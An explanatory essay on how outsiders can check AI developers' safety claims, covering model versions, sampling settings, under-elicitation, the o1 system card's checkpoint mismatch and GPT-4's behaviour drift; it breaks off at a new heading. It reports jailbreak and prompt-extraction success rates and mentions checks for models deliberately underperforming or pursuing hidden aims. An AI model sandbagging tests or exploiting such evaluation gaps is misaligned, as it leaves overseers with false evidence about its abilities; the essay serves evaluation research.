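# Checking AI companies' safety claims: model versions, sampling settings and selective reporting of test runs

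## What is needed to repeat a safety evaluation

Companies that build large language models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. When they release a model, they publish some of the results in a system card, which some companies call a model card or model report. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of such documents, publishing them gives the public evidence for safety claims and lets third parties examine how the developer ran its tests. A safety claim is a company's statement that a model lacks a dangerous ability, behaves acceptably or has adequate safeguards. The evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests with set tasks, settings and a scoring rule. A run is one complete execution of an evaluation on one model with one set of settings.

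Replication means running an evaluation again, independently, to see whether the result recurs, which is a stronger check than reading about the test. Third-party evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test its models or check its tests, are best placed to do this, but they often cannot. The tested version may never have left the company, or the system card may omit the settings. The company may also have published only the favourable results from a larger set, a practice known as selective disclosure. NIST, the US government's standards institute, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

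### The conditions behind one number

Suppose a company reports that its new model gives a forbidden answer, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, to 10 of 500 test prompts, or 2%. To get the same figure, an outsider has to match at least ten conditions, and a change in any of them can change the result. Nine countries and the European Union have agreed on guidance about what evaluators should record. That guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests of ability and excludes tests of safeguards, but most of its list applies to both.

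Repeating a safety evaluation requires knowing which version of the model was tested. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and developers periodically save the weights as checkpoints. A developer can also make several fine-tuning variants of one base model by training it further in different ways. Safety testers often use a helpful-only model, a variant without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The public variant's 2% score on these prompts is no reason to expect the same score from a helpful-only model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, therefore includes questions about whether the results came from a version other than the released one and whether tests of earlier versions went unreported.

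Customers see only a model's name, not the checkpoint or variant behind it. Some names belong to a snapshot, a dated version that the provider offers under a fixed name. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a different snapshot over time. Researchers often overlook the difference. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and computer security and found that 53 (73.6%) did not identify their models precisely enough for anyone to reproduce the work. None of the 53 discussed the problem, even though the choice of snapshot can change results. Of the same set of attacks, 4.63% succeeded against one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and 16.11% succeeded against another.

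Even a model's correct name and version may not be enough to repeat a safety evaluation. People who run a model often round its weights to fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantisation. Evertz and colleagues measured how this affects safety by giving a model a secret key, instructing it to keep the key secret, and making 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. They tested copies of CodeLlama 7B, a model whose weights anyone can download, from two sources. Without quantisation, the two copies revealed the key in 18.21% and 19.39% of attempts. At 4 bits, one revealed it in 15.49% and the other in 58.16%. Readers could not explain this nearly fourfold difference if a paper named the model and the precision but not the source of the copy.

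Repeating an evaluation also requires the parts around the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes an AI model, the trained network, from an AI system, which is that network built into a product with an interface, data connections and safety filters. Two of these parts matter a great deal for the 2% claim: the system prompt, which is text the provider places before whatever the user types, and filters, which are separate programs that block or change inputs and outputs. If a filter catches nine forbidden answers in ten, a system that scores 2% contains a model that scores 20%. Both figures are correct, but the 2% supports only a claim about the system.

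Repeating an evaluation also requires the sampling settings, which control how software picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from the probabilities the model computes. Temperature governs how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Top-p and top-k restrict the choice to the more probable tokens, and the random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. Evaluators who record all of these still do not get identical answers every time. The International Network warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests into batches. Many current models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much computation the model uses before it answers.

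Outside researchers can usually report full sampling settings only for models they run themselves. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a paper on comparing the safety of models, has a complete table of settings for the models it ran locally, with a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20. For GPT-5, which it accessed through OpenAI's API, it lists only "default parameters".

The remaining conditions concern the test. The harness is the software around the model during an evaluation, including its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying, and it must be the same each time. The 500 prompts must also have the same wording. The judge that decides which answers count as forbidden is often another language model. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a panel of judges from four providers re-scored the same saved answers, and how safe the models appeared depended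 on the judge.

A scoring rule also covers how to count repeated attempts. Suppose an evaluator asks each of 500 prompts ten times and counts a prompt as a failure if any of the ten answers is forbidden. If every prompt has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, the share that fails at least once is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If instead ten prompts fail every time and the other 490 never do, the share is 2%. A single run gives a figure of about 2% in both cases, but the two models are very different for someone deciding whether a persistent user could extract a forbidden answer. The number of runs is therefore part of the claim. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single attempt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts.

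### Three kinds of check

An outsider can test the company's figure in three ways, which make different demands on the company.

The least demanding way to repeat an evaluation is to re-analyse the company's own data. This requires the saved prompts, answers and scores, but not access to the model. The archive behind *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* contains every prompt, answer, score and judge's comment, so a reader can recompute each rate and margin of error. *When No Benchmark Exists* also archives its models' outputs for this purpose. An outsider can use such files to find arithmetic errors and to try a stricter judge on the ten failures and the 490 passes. The files cannot show whether the answers came from the model the company later sold, or whether the company withheld another set of 500 answers.

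Rerunning the test is replication in the strict sense, and it requires every condition listed above. It also requires a standard for agreement, because results vary between runs. If the true rate on these prompts is 2%, chance typically moves the count by up to about three. Seven or thirteen forbidden answers would therefore be consistent with the company's ten, but thirty would need an explanation. This comparison applies only to the 500 prompts. A 2026 NIST report on the statistics of AI evaluation treats a score on a fixed set of questions and a score for the wider population of similar questions as separate claims. If the 500 prompts are a random sample of all the nerve-agent requests that people might type, ten failures give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6% for the rate in that wider population. The interval means very little if the company chose the prompts by hand.

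The last kind of check examines the claim by a different method from the company's. An evaluator might write new prompts, or spend a week trying to break the safeguards. If she gets forbidden answers from 60% of her prompts, the company's 2% figure may still be accurate, but the broader claim that the safeguards are adequate does not hold.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, divides outside work on a company's safety claims into confirmation and robustness assessments. (It adds a third function, supplementation, in which outsiders provide the developer with expertise or extra staff.) Confirmation stays within the developer's framework. It includes replication, review of whether a test measures what it should, and "holistic review", which follows the reasoning from results to conclusion. Re-analysis of data also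 belongs here, although the report does not list it separately. Robustness assessments use methods the assessor chooses. The report's examples are METR, which tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that pursue hidden aims. Attacks on safeguards also belong in this category.

The Forum says that replication requires a near-identical model version and full documentation, "from exact prompts to scoring rubrics", and concedes that this is often hard to achieve. It suggests that assessors concentrate on surprising results and on those close to a decision threshold. This seems sensible, since a small error can change the decision when a model falls just below a company's danger threshold.

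Even a successful replication may not show whether a company's safety conclusion is justified. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses OpenAI's biology tests of its model o3. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached that point. o3 did well on the first of four tests and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. An outsider could reproduce all four scores and still be unable to judge OpenAI's conclusion because, according to the post, the company did not explain how it got from the scores to that conclusion or which scores would have changed it. Assessing that reasoning requires a holistic review.

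### What a closed model allows

Most models that companies make safety claims about are closed, meaning that users can send text and get text back but the weights stay with the company. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines what a researcher can validly conclude from such a model. The paper is about scientific research in general, but its analysis also applies to safety evaluations, which use a model's past outputs to infer its future ones. It identifies three problems.

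A test result remains informative about a named model only while that name refers to the same system. Providers update their products, sometimes without an announcement, and retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat a study that used them. Hardware, software and quantisation can also change the outputs, and providers rarely disclose them. Michaelov and colleagues think a provider could reduce the problem by letting users specify the exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving credible assurances that it does both. They add, "To our knowledge, none provide these features and assurances," meaning the full combination. Dated snapshots do exist, but providers retire them, and users have to trust the provider about which model runs under a given name.

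The credit assignment problem arises because the user tests a whole system and cannot tell which part produced the answer. Hidden system prompts, filters, web search and undisclosed ways of picking the next word can all affect the text the user sees. If our imaginary company's figure falls from 2% to 1% after an update, the model may have become better at refusing, or someone may have tightened a filter. This distinction matters much more for a claim about the model than for a claim about the product. Michaelov and colleagues accept that, once the versioning problem is solved, researchers could evaluate and compare closed systems as complete commercial products, if they draw no conclusions about why one behaves better than another.

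Information restriction is a problem because a model's text alone is weak evidence. A researcher with the weights can calculate the probability of any answer, including those the model did not give. For the safety claim, this would show how likely a forbidden answer was in each of the 490 cases where the model gave an acceptable one. Asking the model for these probabilities is no substitute, because it has no direct access to them and the number it writes may not match them.

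The table gives Michaelov and colleagues' verdict on each kind of inference. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download and run the model.

| What the researcher wants to establish | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| That some system did a certain thing at least once | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| A candidate solution that others can verify, such as a proof | Sufficient | Sufficient |
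| How a model performs or behaves (evaluation) | Only in principle, after dealing with versioning | Sufficient |
| How models differ (comparison) | Only in principle, after dealing with versioning and credit assignment | Sufficient |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judged from behaviour | Only in principle, after dealing with all three problems | Sufficient |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judged from its internal workings | Not sufficient | Sometimes; may need training data or code |

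The first and third rows imply that outsiders with ordinary access to a closed model can refute a company's safety claims more easily than they can confirm them. If an outsider shows that the model gave one forbidden answer, that refutes a claim that it never does, although the company can reply that the model has changed since. She cannot confirm that the model gives forbidden answers 2% of the time, because that is a claim about how the model will go on behaving.

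"Sufficient" in the last column also needs qualifying. The CodeLlama results show that, even with an open-weight model, downloading the weights does not make an evaluation repeatable unless the evaluator also records which copy and which precision she used. Michaelov and colleagues ask researchers to report their software and hardware and to keep a copy of the model where they can.

Hurel and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and read the answers, with only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds features such as the probabilities of output words, control over sampling, the system prompt and permission to fine-tune. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and the company's internal findings. Someone who wants to rerun the 500 prompts under the company's own conditions needs at least grey-box access, if only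 to see the system prompt and set the temperature.

### Which way the incentive points

All this matters more because errors in company tests are probably not random. Their likely direction depends on the claim.

Companies benefit from high scores when they advertise what a model can do. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how developers' reports can make a model look better than it is. Its example is Google's PaLM, which came to be regarded as worse for most purposes than the earlier GPT-3.5, although a reader who trusted the announcement would have concluded the opposite. This evidence concerns capability benchmarks, not safety findings. The article also says that exaggeration need not be deliberate, since measuring a model's performance is difficult.

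A company that claims a model lacks a dangerous ability benefits from a low score, and weak testing can easily produce one. The tester can use a clumsy harness, allow little reasoning effort, stop after one attempt, or leave the safeguards on and count refusals as inability to do the task. The International Network warns that without elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, an evaluation can badly underestimate the model. Weak testing can therefore have the same effect as running a test several times and publishing the most convenient run, but it is harder to detect because there are no hidden results to find.

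*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), a LessWrong post from Zach Stein-Perlman's project AI Lab Watch, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic underestimate their models because they do too little to draw out the models' capabilities in testing, and that they share too little for outsiders to tell by how much. For example, Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours, but the post says the model seemed substantially under-elicited on at least one of the tests behind that claim. These are one critic's readings of published reports, and if the reports do omit the necessary details, the critic cannot establish the size of the error either. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related argument in 2026 that tests of how models behave are less reliable than system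 cards present them.

None of this proves that companies test weakly on purpose, since a team short of time before a release can unintentionally fail to draw out a model's full capabilities. But a developer has much more reason to look for a bug in the test harness after a surprisingly low score on a product benchmark than after one on a weapons test.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability, which happens when a tester keeps adjusting prompts until the score on a given set of questions peaks. The International Network's remedy is to divide the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, some 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final result, which the tester does not look at beforehand. Of 500 questions, only 100 to 150 would count towards the published figure, so its margin of error would be wider.

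For claims that a model cannot give dangerous help, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch, 2024) recommends giving evaluators more access than users will have. It recommends a version without safety filters or training against harmful answers, and ideally permission to fine-tune it. An expert who gets only refusals has not learned whether the model could help without them. If an expert with the fuller access cannot get dangerous help from the model, an ordinary user is less likely to.

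### Why developers limit access

Developers give several reasons for limiting what they share. The Frontier Model Forum mentions the time and computing power that a full replication takes, methods that would reveal sensitive information or company secrets, and technical infrastructure that a company cannot share securely. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support and drew on workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists, describe worries about leaked intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering. The risks they list include theft of the model, stolen login credentials and access that outlasts the evaluation. An unfiltered version is useful to an evaluator because it answers requests that filters would block, which also makes it dangerous if someone malicious gets access to it.

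Stein-Perlman adds that companies have a reason to limit access before release, because product plans, release dates or examples of bad behaviour are more likely to leak when more people see the model. He is less convinced by the argument that access takes a lot of engineering work. Anthropic had said that its work with METR required "significant science and engineering support", without explaining why. He grants that deep access may be a hard engineering problem but does not see how giving an evaluator ordinary query access, with or without the filters, could be one.

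The strength of these reasons depends on what the company is withholding. They are strong for the weights and for an unfiltered model. They are fairly strong for test prompts about weapons, which may be hazardous and which lose their value as tests once later models are trained on them. A company may also regard its harness or system prompt as a trade secret, but it could still show them to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Disclosing the temperature, the reasoning effort, the number of runs and the name of the checkpoint would give little help to a thief, and a company can include all four in a system card with very little work.

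## The o1 system card: safety tests run partly on an earlier version

OpenAI's system card for its model o1 did not name the checkpoints tested, and two weeks of public confusion followed. OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, on 5 December 2024. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) rated the model's overall risk as medium, which company policy allowed. Readers soon noticed that o1 scored lower on several of the tests behind this rating than o1-preview, the early version released in September.

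The rating follows OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that at the time covered four dangers: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, including the ability to copy itself, improve itself or acquire resources. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rates each danger Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the company may release a model only if its rating with safeguards is Medium or below. The group rated o1 Medium for weapons and persuasion and Low for hacking and autonomy, so OpenAI was claiming that o1 had no High-level ability in any of the four areas.

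### What OpenAI disclosed

In the original card, OpenAI described the model in its preparedness tests as "near-final" and wrote that METR had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint". It also warned that the released model's scores might differ slightly. A careful reader could infer that some tests had not used the released version, but could not tell how the versions differed or which one had produced the refusal scores.

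The weak scores came mostly from tests of practical computer work. With 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, o1 solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the college ones and 13% of the professional ones, while o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% with ten attempts, 13 percentage points more than o1.

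The analyst Dylan Patel asked on social media what OpenAI had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. In another thread he wrote that the preparedness results came from "an earlier checkpoint that does not follow instructions as well". When asked why OpenAI did not retest the model and revise the card, he said that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards, and that the preparedness tests exist to certify that a model is not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities.

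Zvi Mowshowitz collected these exchanges in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and objected that a company cannot check a model for dangerous abilities by testing a substantially worse one under the same name. He also thought the scores were too low to be credible even for a weaker checkpoint, which suggested to him that OpenAI had not gotten the model to show its full abilities. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released o1, and two days later he had no substantive reply.

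On 19 December OpenAI added a section on the scope of testing to the web version of the card. The section named two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release, and assigned most of the tests to one or the other. Some of these assignments do not match descriptions elsewhere in the card.

| Tests | Checkpoint named by OpenAI | Details elsewhere in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, repeating training data, false statements, bias | o1-dec5-release | No conflict |
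| Safety of the chain of reasoning | o1-dec5-release | OpenAI describes running the deception monitor and the tests of reasoning summaries on answers from o1-preview |
| Performance in 14 languages besides English | o1-dec5-release | No conflict |
| Conflicts between system, developer and user instructions | Not named separately | No version given |
| External red teaming (outside experts looking for risks, including Apollo Research and METR) | o1-near-final-checkpoint | Testers had "various snapshots" between October and early December |
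| Preparedness tests | o1-near-final-checkpoint | Some used a separate version without safety training |

Writing before this addition, Mowshowitz wrongly presumed that METR had tested the final o1 and wrongly assumed that the refusal and jailbreak scores came from the weaker checkpoint. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), o1 scored 0.72, down from 0.84 for o1-preview. Because he attributed the lower score to the weaker checkpoint, Mowshowitz hoped that the released model had reversed the decline. According to OpenAI's addition, the released model was the one that scored 0.72.

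### Why a weaker tested version is a problem

OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the training after the near-final checkpoint had brought only "incremental post-training improvements", such as better format following and instruction following, to an unchanged base model. (Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into a product.)

Tests on an earlier checkpoint give stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. If a weak version can do something dangerous, a better-trained version almost certainly can too, unless the later training removed the ability. But a better-trained version may succeed where the weak one failed. OpenAI was claiming that an ability was absent, based on tests of the version that followed instructions less well.

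In many of these tests, a model's score depends on whether it follows instructions. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by issuing commands to a computer, scores nothing for a correct method of breaking into a server if it writes the command in the wrong format. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed in its checkpoint of o1 were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly, even after METR had adapted its harness to the model.

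Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 30 of 100 tasks and that 49 of its 70 failures are spurious. That means it solved 30 of the 51 tasks where the test worked as intended, or 59%. If later training removed every spurious failure, and the affected tasks were no harder than the rest, the model would also solve about 29 of those 49 tasks. Its score would rise from 30 to about 59, although it had learned nothing new about the subject of the test.

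The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes ran into the same trouble. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published on 18 December 2024, the version they received had problems with calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. o1 still solved only 36% of the UK institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, against 46% for the best comparison model. On the US institute's set of 40 challenges, however, it led by 45% to 35%. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tools might do better, and they declined to make claims about other versions. In the full technical report, NIST (2024) called the results a partial assessment "at a particular point in time".

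OpenAI had cautioned that its preparedness results were a lower bound on what the model could do, since better prompting, further training or longer attempts might bring out more. Mowshowitz replied that judging a model safe requires an upper bound. Testing can't strictly establish one, because there is always another prompt to try, but a developer can at least avoid the causes of underestimation it already knows about.

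### When results carry over from one checkpoint to another

Developers keep training models until shortly before release, and some tests take weeks of experts' time, so requiring every result to come from the final checkpoint would be expensive. It would also be stricter than necessary. Let *s* be the earlier checkpoint's score on a test, *g* the gain from later training, and *T* the score at which the company would raise its danger rating. The old result still supports the rating if *s* + *g* is below *T*, with some allowance for chance variation. Testers can estimate *g* more easily if they know what kind of training came afterwards, and they can measure it by rerunning some of the tests. They need a more accurate value when *s* is close to *T*.

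OpenAI's argument relied almost entirely on what kind of training the later version had received. The argument is fairly good for multiple-choice questions about virology or nuclear engineering, because a model doesn't learn virology by getting better at following formats, but it is poor for the hacking and autonomy tests. OpenAI had written in the original card that o1 trailed o1-preview on hacking largely because o1-preview followed instructions better. Two weeks later, it gave better instruction following as an example of what the later training had improved. Together, these statements imply that the hacking score would have risen. An unchanged base model is also weak evidence that the later version was no more capable, because o1's main advance over earlier models, its reasoning, came from reinforcement learning (training by reward).

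Rerunning a sample of the tests on the final version would have shown directly whether the results changed. In the hacking challenges, for example, the model has to find a hidden string of text, and software can check whether it did. OpenAI mentions "a final sweep before model launch", but it didn't publish scores from both checkpoints for any preparedness test.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified give some indirect evidence of the size of the gain. This capability benchmark consists of 500 real software problems, and OpenAI also used it as an indicator of dangerous autonomy. The near-final o1 solved 40.9% of them. Eight weeks later, in the system card for its next reasoning model, o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported a score of 48% for o1, using the same open-source harness (Agentless) but only 477 of the tasks. The smaller set cannot explain the whole difference, because even if the near-final checkpoint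 had failed all 23 missing tasks, dropping them would have raised its score only to 42.9%. The remaining five points or so probably came mostly from later training, although part of that training may have followed the 5 December release.

This is because OpenAI had by then changed the model again. OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) announced a version dated 17 December, which the company described as newly post-trained while "maintaining the frontier capabilities" evaluated in the system card. It reported a score of 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified for this version. OpenAI stated in a footnote to the system card that the card did not cover this version. Developers who bought access to it were therefore relying on preparedness results from two versions earlier.

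How much this matters depends on how far o1 was from the next risk level, which differed between the four dangers. The margin for hacking looks comfortable. OpenAI had rated o1-preview Low despite its higher scores, and it later gave o3-mini the same rating with 61%, 21% and 21% on a slightly revised set of challenges. The released o1 could therefore have gained eight points on the college and professional challenges without reaching a level that OpenAI considered Medium. The margin for persuasion is narrower, but better formatting seems unlikely to close it. Human raters placed o1's arguments at about the 80th to 90th percentile of human writers, and OpenAI set the threshold for clearly superhuman performance above the 95th.

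The margin for weapons is harder to judge because OpenAI published no score at which its rating would change. Experts in chemical and biological weapons tested a version of o1 without safety training and rated 22 of their 34 scenarios Medium, 12 Low and none High. These ratings suggest that o1 was some distance from High, but they don't show how far.

Of OpenAI's ratings for o1, the Low rating for autonomy had the least support. OpenAI raised o3-mini to Medium for autonomy, citing in particular its performance on SWE-bench Verified. o3-mini got its best score, 61%, with internal tools that OpenAI had built for editing and debugging files. With Agentless, a harness used for both models, the released o3-mini scored 39% and the later version of o1 scored 48%. o1 did not support file-editing tools at the time, so the two models could not be compared using the internal tools. Still, o1's higher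 score with Agentless makes its Low rating hard to defend with confidence.

A Medium rating for autonomy would not have blocked the release. Mowshowitz wrote that he would be surprised if o1 deserved a High rating in any area, but not if it deserved Medium in more of them. Releasing o1 was therefore probably consistent with OpenAI's policy. He was more worried that the same combination of an older checkpoint and weak elicitation could one day lead a company to rate a High model as Medium.

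### Later system cards

OpenAI handled the question of model versions better in the o3-mini system card of 31 January 2025. Like the o1 card, it named a near-final and a launched checkpoint, but it attributed only the external red teaming and two persuasion tests to the near-final one, and it named that version again when describing those tests. Both persuasion tests depended on human judges, which makes them slow to repeat.

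OpenAI wrote that all other evaluations used the final model, but the 61% score on SWE-bench Verified came from "a non-final checkpoint that differs slightly" from the launch candidate. The mismatch is less troubling here than it was for o1, because OpenAI used this score to conclude that the model had an ability and to raise its danger rating. That conclusion still holds if the final version was somewhat better.

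Outside evaluators depend on the developer for the version they test. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what eight developers had given outside evaluators. Most of the information came from the developers' survey answers or publications.

| Company and model | Version given to outsiders | Highest level of access reported | Basis |
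|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An early snapshot (UK AI Security Institute); a pre-deployment snapshot (Apollo Research) | Queries through an API | Partly Anthropic's own website |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates | Helpful-only or base model | No source marked; wording close to OpenAI's survey answers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preview version 05-06 | Queries with safety filters off | Self-reported: technical report and survey |
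| xAI, Grok-4 | Same version as released, for the final round of safety tests | Helpful-only or base model | Self-reported: survey |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model | Self-reported: survey |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No information | No information | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No information | No information | None |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | No information | No information | None |

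These answers don't show which evaluator had which version. If one organisation tested an early GPT-5 checkpoint for bioweapons knowledge and another tested the launch candidate for deception, OpenAI's answer would be true, but the bioweapons result would raise the same question as o1's results did. The access column has a similar weakness because it gives only the highest level that any evaluator received. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, OpenAI had described the testing of o3 in nearly the same words. xAI had reported in that survey that it commissioned no external tests before release, so its answer for Grok-4 was a considerable change.

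In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic reports deliberately testing several versions of its models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a check on the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic randomly drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture of two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only one. Another Claude model then searched them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, and unhelpful answers. This check might have revealed whether a model had scored badly because it would not cooperate. However, the check was light, as Anthropic acknowledged, and relied on one of the company's own models as the judge.

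### Why evaluators need a helpful-only model as well

Testing only the release version would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because a released model refuses many of the questions used to measure danger. OpenAI had biologists compare o1's answers on biological threats with experts' answers, but left the release-type models out of the totals because they consistently refused at certain stages. Users sometimes get past such refusals with a jailbreak, and anyone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

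OpenAI therefore also tests helpful-only models, which it calls pre-mitigation models. In one o3-mini test, an agent had to order DNA through a web browser. The pre-mitigation version succeeded in 92% of attempts and the released version in none. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the released version probably refused. An evaluator with access to only that version might have concluded that o3-mini lacked the ability to place the order.

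A low score from a helpful-only model, after serious efforts to draw out its abilities, is evidence that the model lacks the ability, and that evidence holds whether or not the safeguards work. Testing claims about the safeguards themselves, such as how often the model refuses or how well it resists jailbreaks, requires the release version.

OpenAI ran nuclear and radiological tests on both the pre-mitigation and released versions of o3-mini. Ten experts held 123 conversations with the pre-mitigation model and initially rated eight of them High, but further reviewers lowered all eight to Medium or Low. OpenAI then gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the released model, which mostly refused, and every response was rated Low. The conversations with the pre-mitigation model are evidence about what o3-mini could contribute to a weapon, while the refusals show only that the safeguards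 held against a small set of prompts that nobody had designed to defeat them.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported its findings on ability and refusal separately for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The helpful-only version remained far from able to run such a campaign on its own, and the fully trained version continued to refuse. The finding about ability would still hold if someone found a way around the refusals.

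The helpful-only version may not be the stronger of the two, because its post-training differs from the product's, which can make it worse at some tasks. On questions about correcting laboratory protocols, the pre-mitigation o3-mini scored 18% and the released version 23%. For one set of autonomy tests in the o1 card, OpenAI plotted whichever version had the higher success rate, which is the cautious choice when the claim is that an ability is absent. The helpful-only model also has to come from a late stage of training. Tests of one made from a checkpoint that still garbles its commands would underestimate the product's abilities, for the same reason that tests of the near-final o1 probably did.

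## Hosted models that change or are withdrawn

Even if a company's system card correctly names the version tested, the company controls which model customers later get under that name. An outsider who tries to repeat a test three months after release may get a different model or find that the original has been withdrawn. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, and found large differences between versions released three months apart.

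### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

At the time, OpenAI offered a March and a June snapshot of each model through its API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. Chen and colleagues gave all four snapshots the same prompts, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. The tasks included arithmetic, programming, medical exam questions, opinion surveys and requests that a model is supposed to refuse.

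The result that made the news was about arithmetic, so it concerns capability rather than safety. In the first version of the paper, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that it answered correctly 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made its best model worse.

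Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% and one that always answers "no" scores zero, even if neither can recognise a prime. They gave the four snapshots 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30, so that the models could not take shortcuts. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the update had changed GPT-4's default guess and that neither version could ever do the task.

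Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1%, but the March score is weak evidence that the model had a real skill at finding primes to lose. They drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%, though the match may be a coincidence.

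A clearer change was that GPT-4 stopped writing out its reasoning when prompted to work step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change. It also affected a task that GPT-4 could not answer with a default yes or no, which was to count how many numbers in a short interval have a certain arithmetical property. GPT-4's accuracy on that task dropped from 83.6% to 35.2%.

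The table gives some of Chen and colleagues' other results. The first two rows concern safety and the last two capability.

| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered directly (of 100) | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Programs that passed the tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
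| Programs that passed after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The programming results show how a small change in behaviour can look like a loss of ability. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which made most of the programs fail. When the marks were removed, it solved more problems than the March version.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model acquires mostly in its first stage of training, from behaviour, which companies adjust cheaply and often by fine-tuning. Only GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which was good news for anyone worried that it had become less intelligent. But such changes can make safety claims out of date, because refusing a dangerous request is behaviour. Anyone who quoted the March jailbreak figure for the June version would have reported two and a half times its failure rate, and an update could just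 as easily have raised the rate. Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability should last longer, although fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that earlier tests missed.

These differences were much larger than the random variation between runs of an unchanged model. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, while two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

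Narayanan and Kapoor could test the models on composite numbers because OpenAI still offered all four snapshots. Michaelov and colleagues note that both GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody outside OpenAI could run that test on them today. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' responses, so readers can still rescore the old answers.

### How a model changes under the same name

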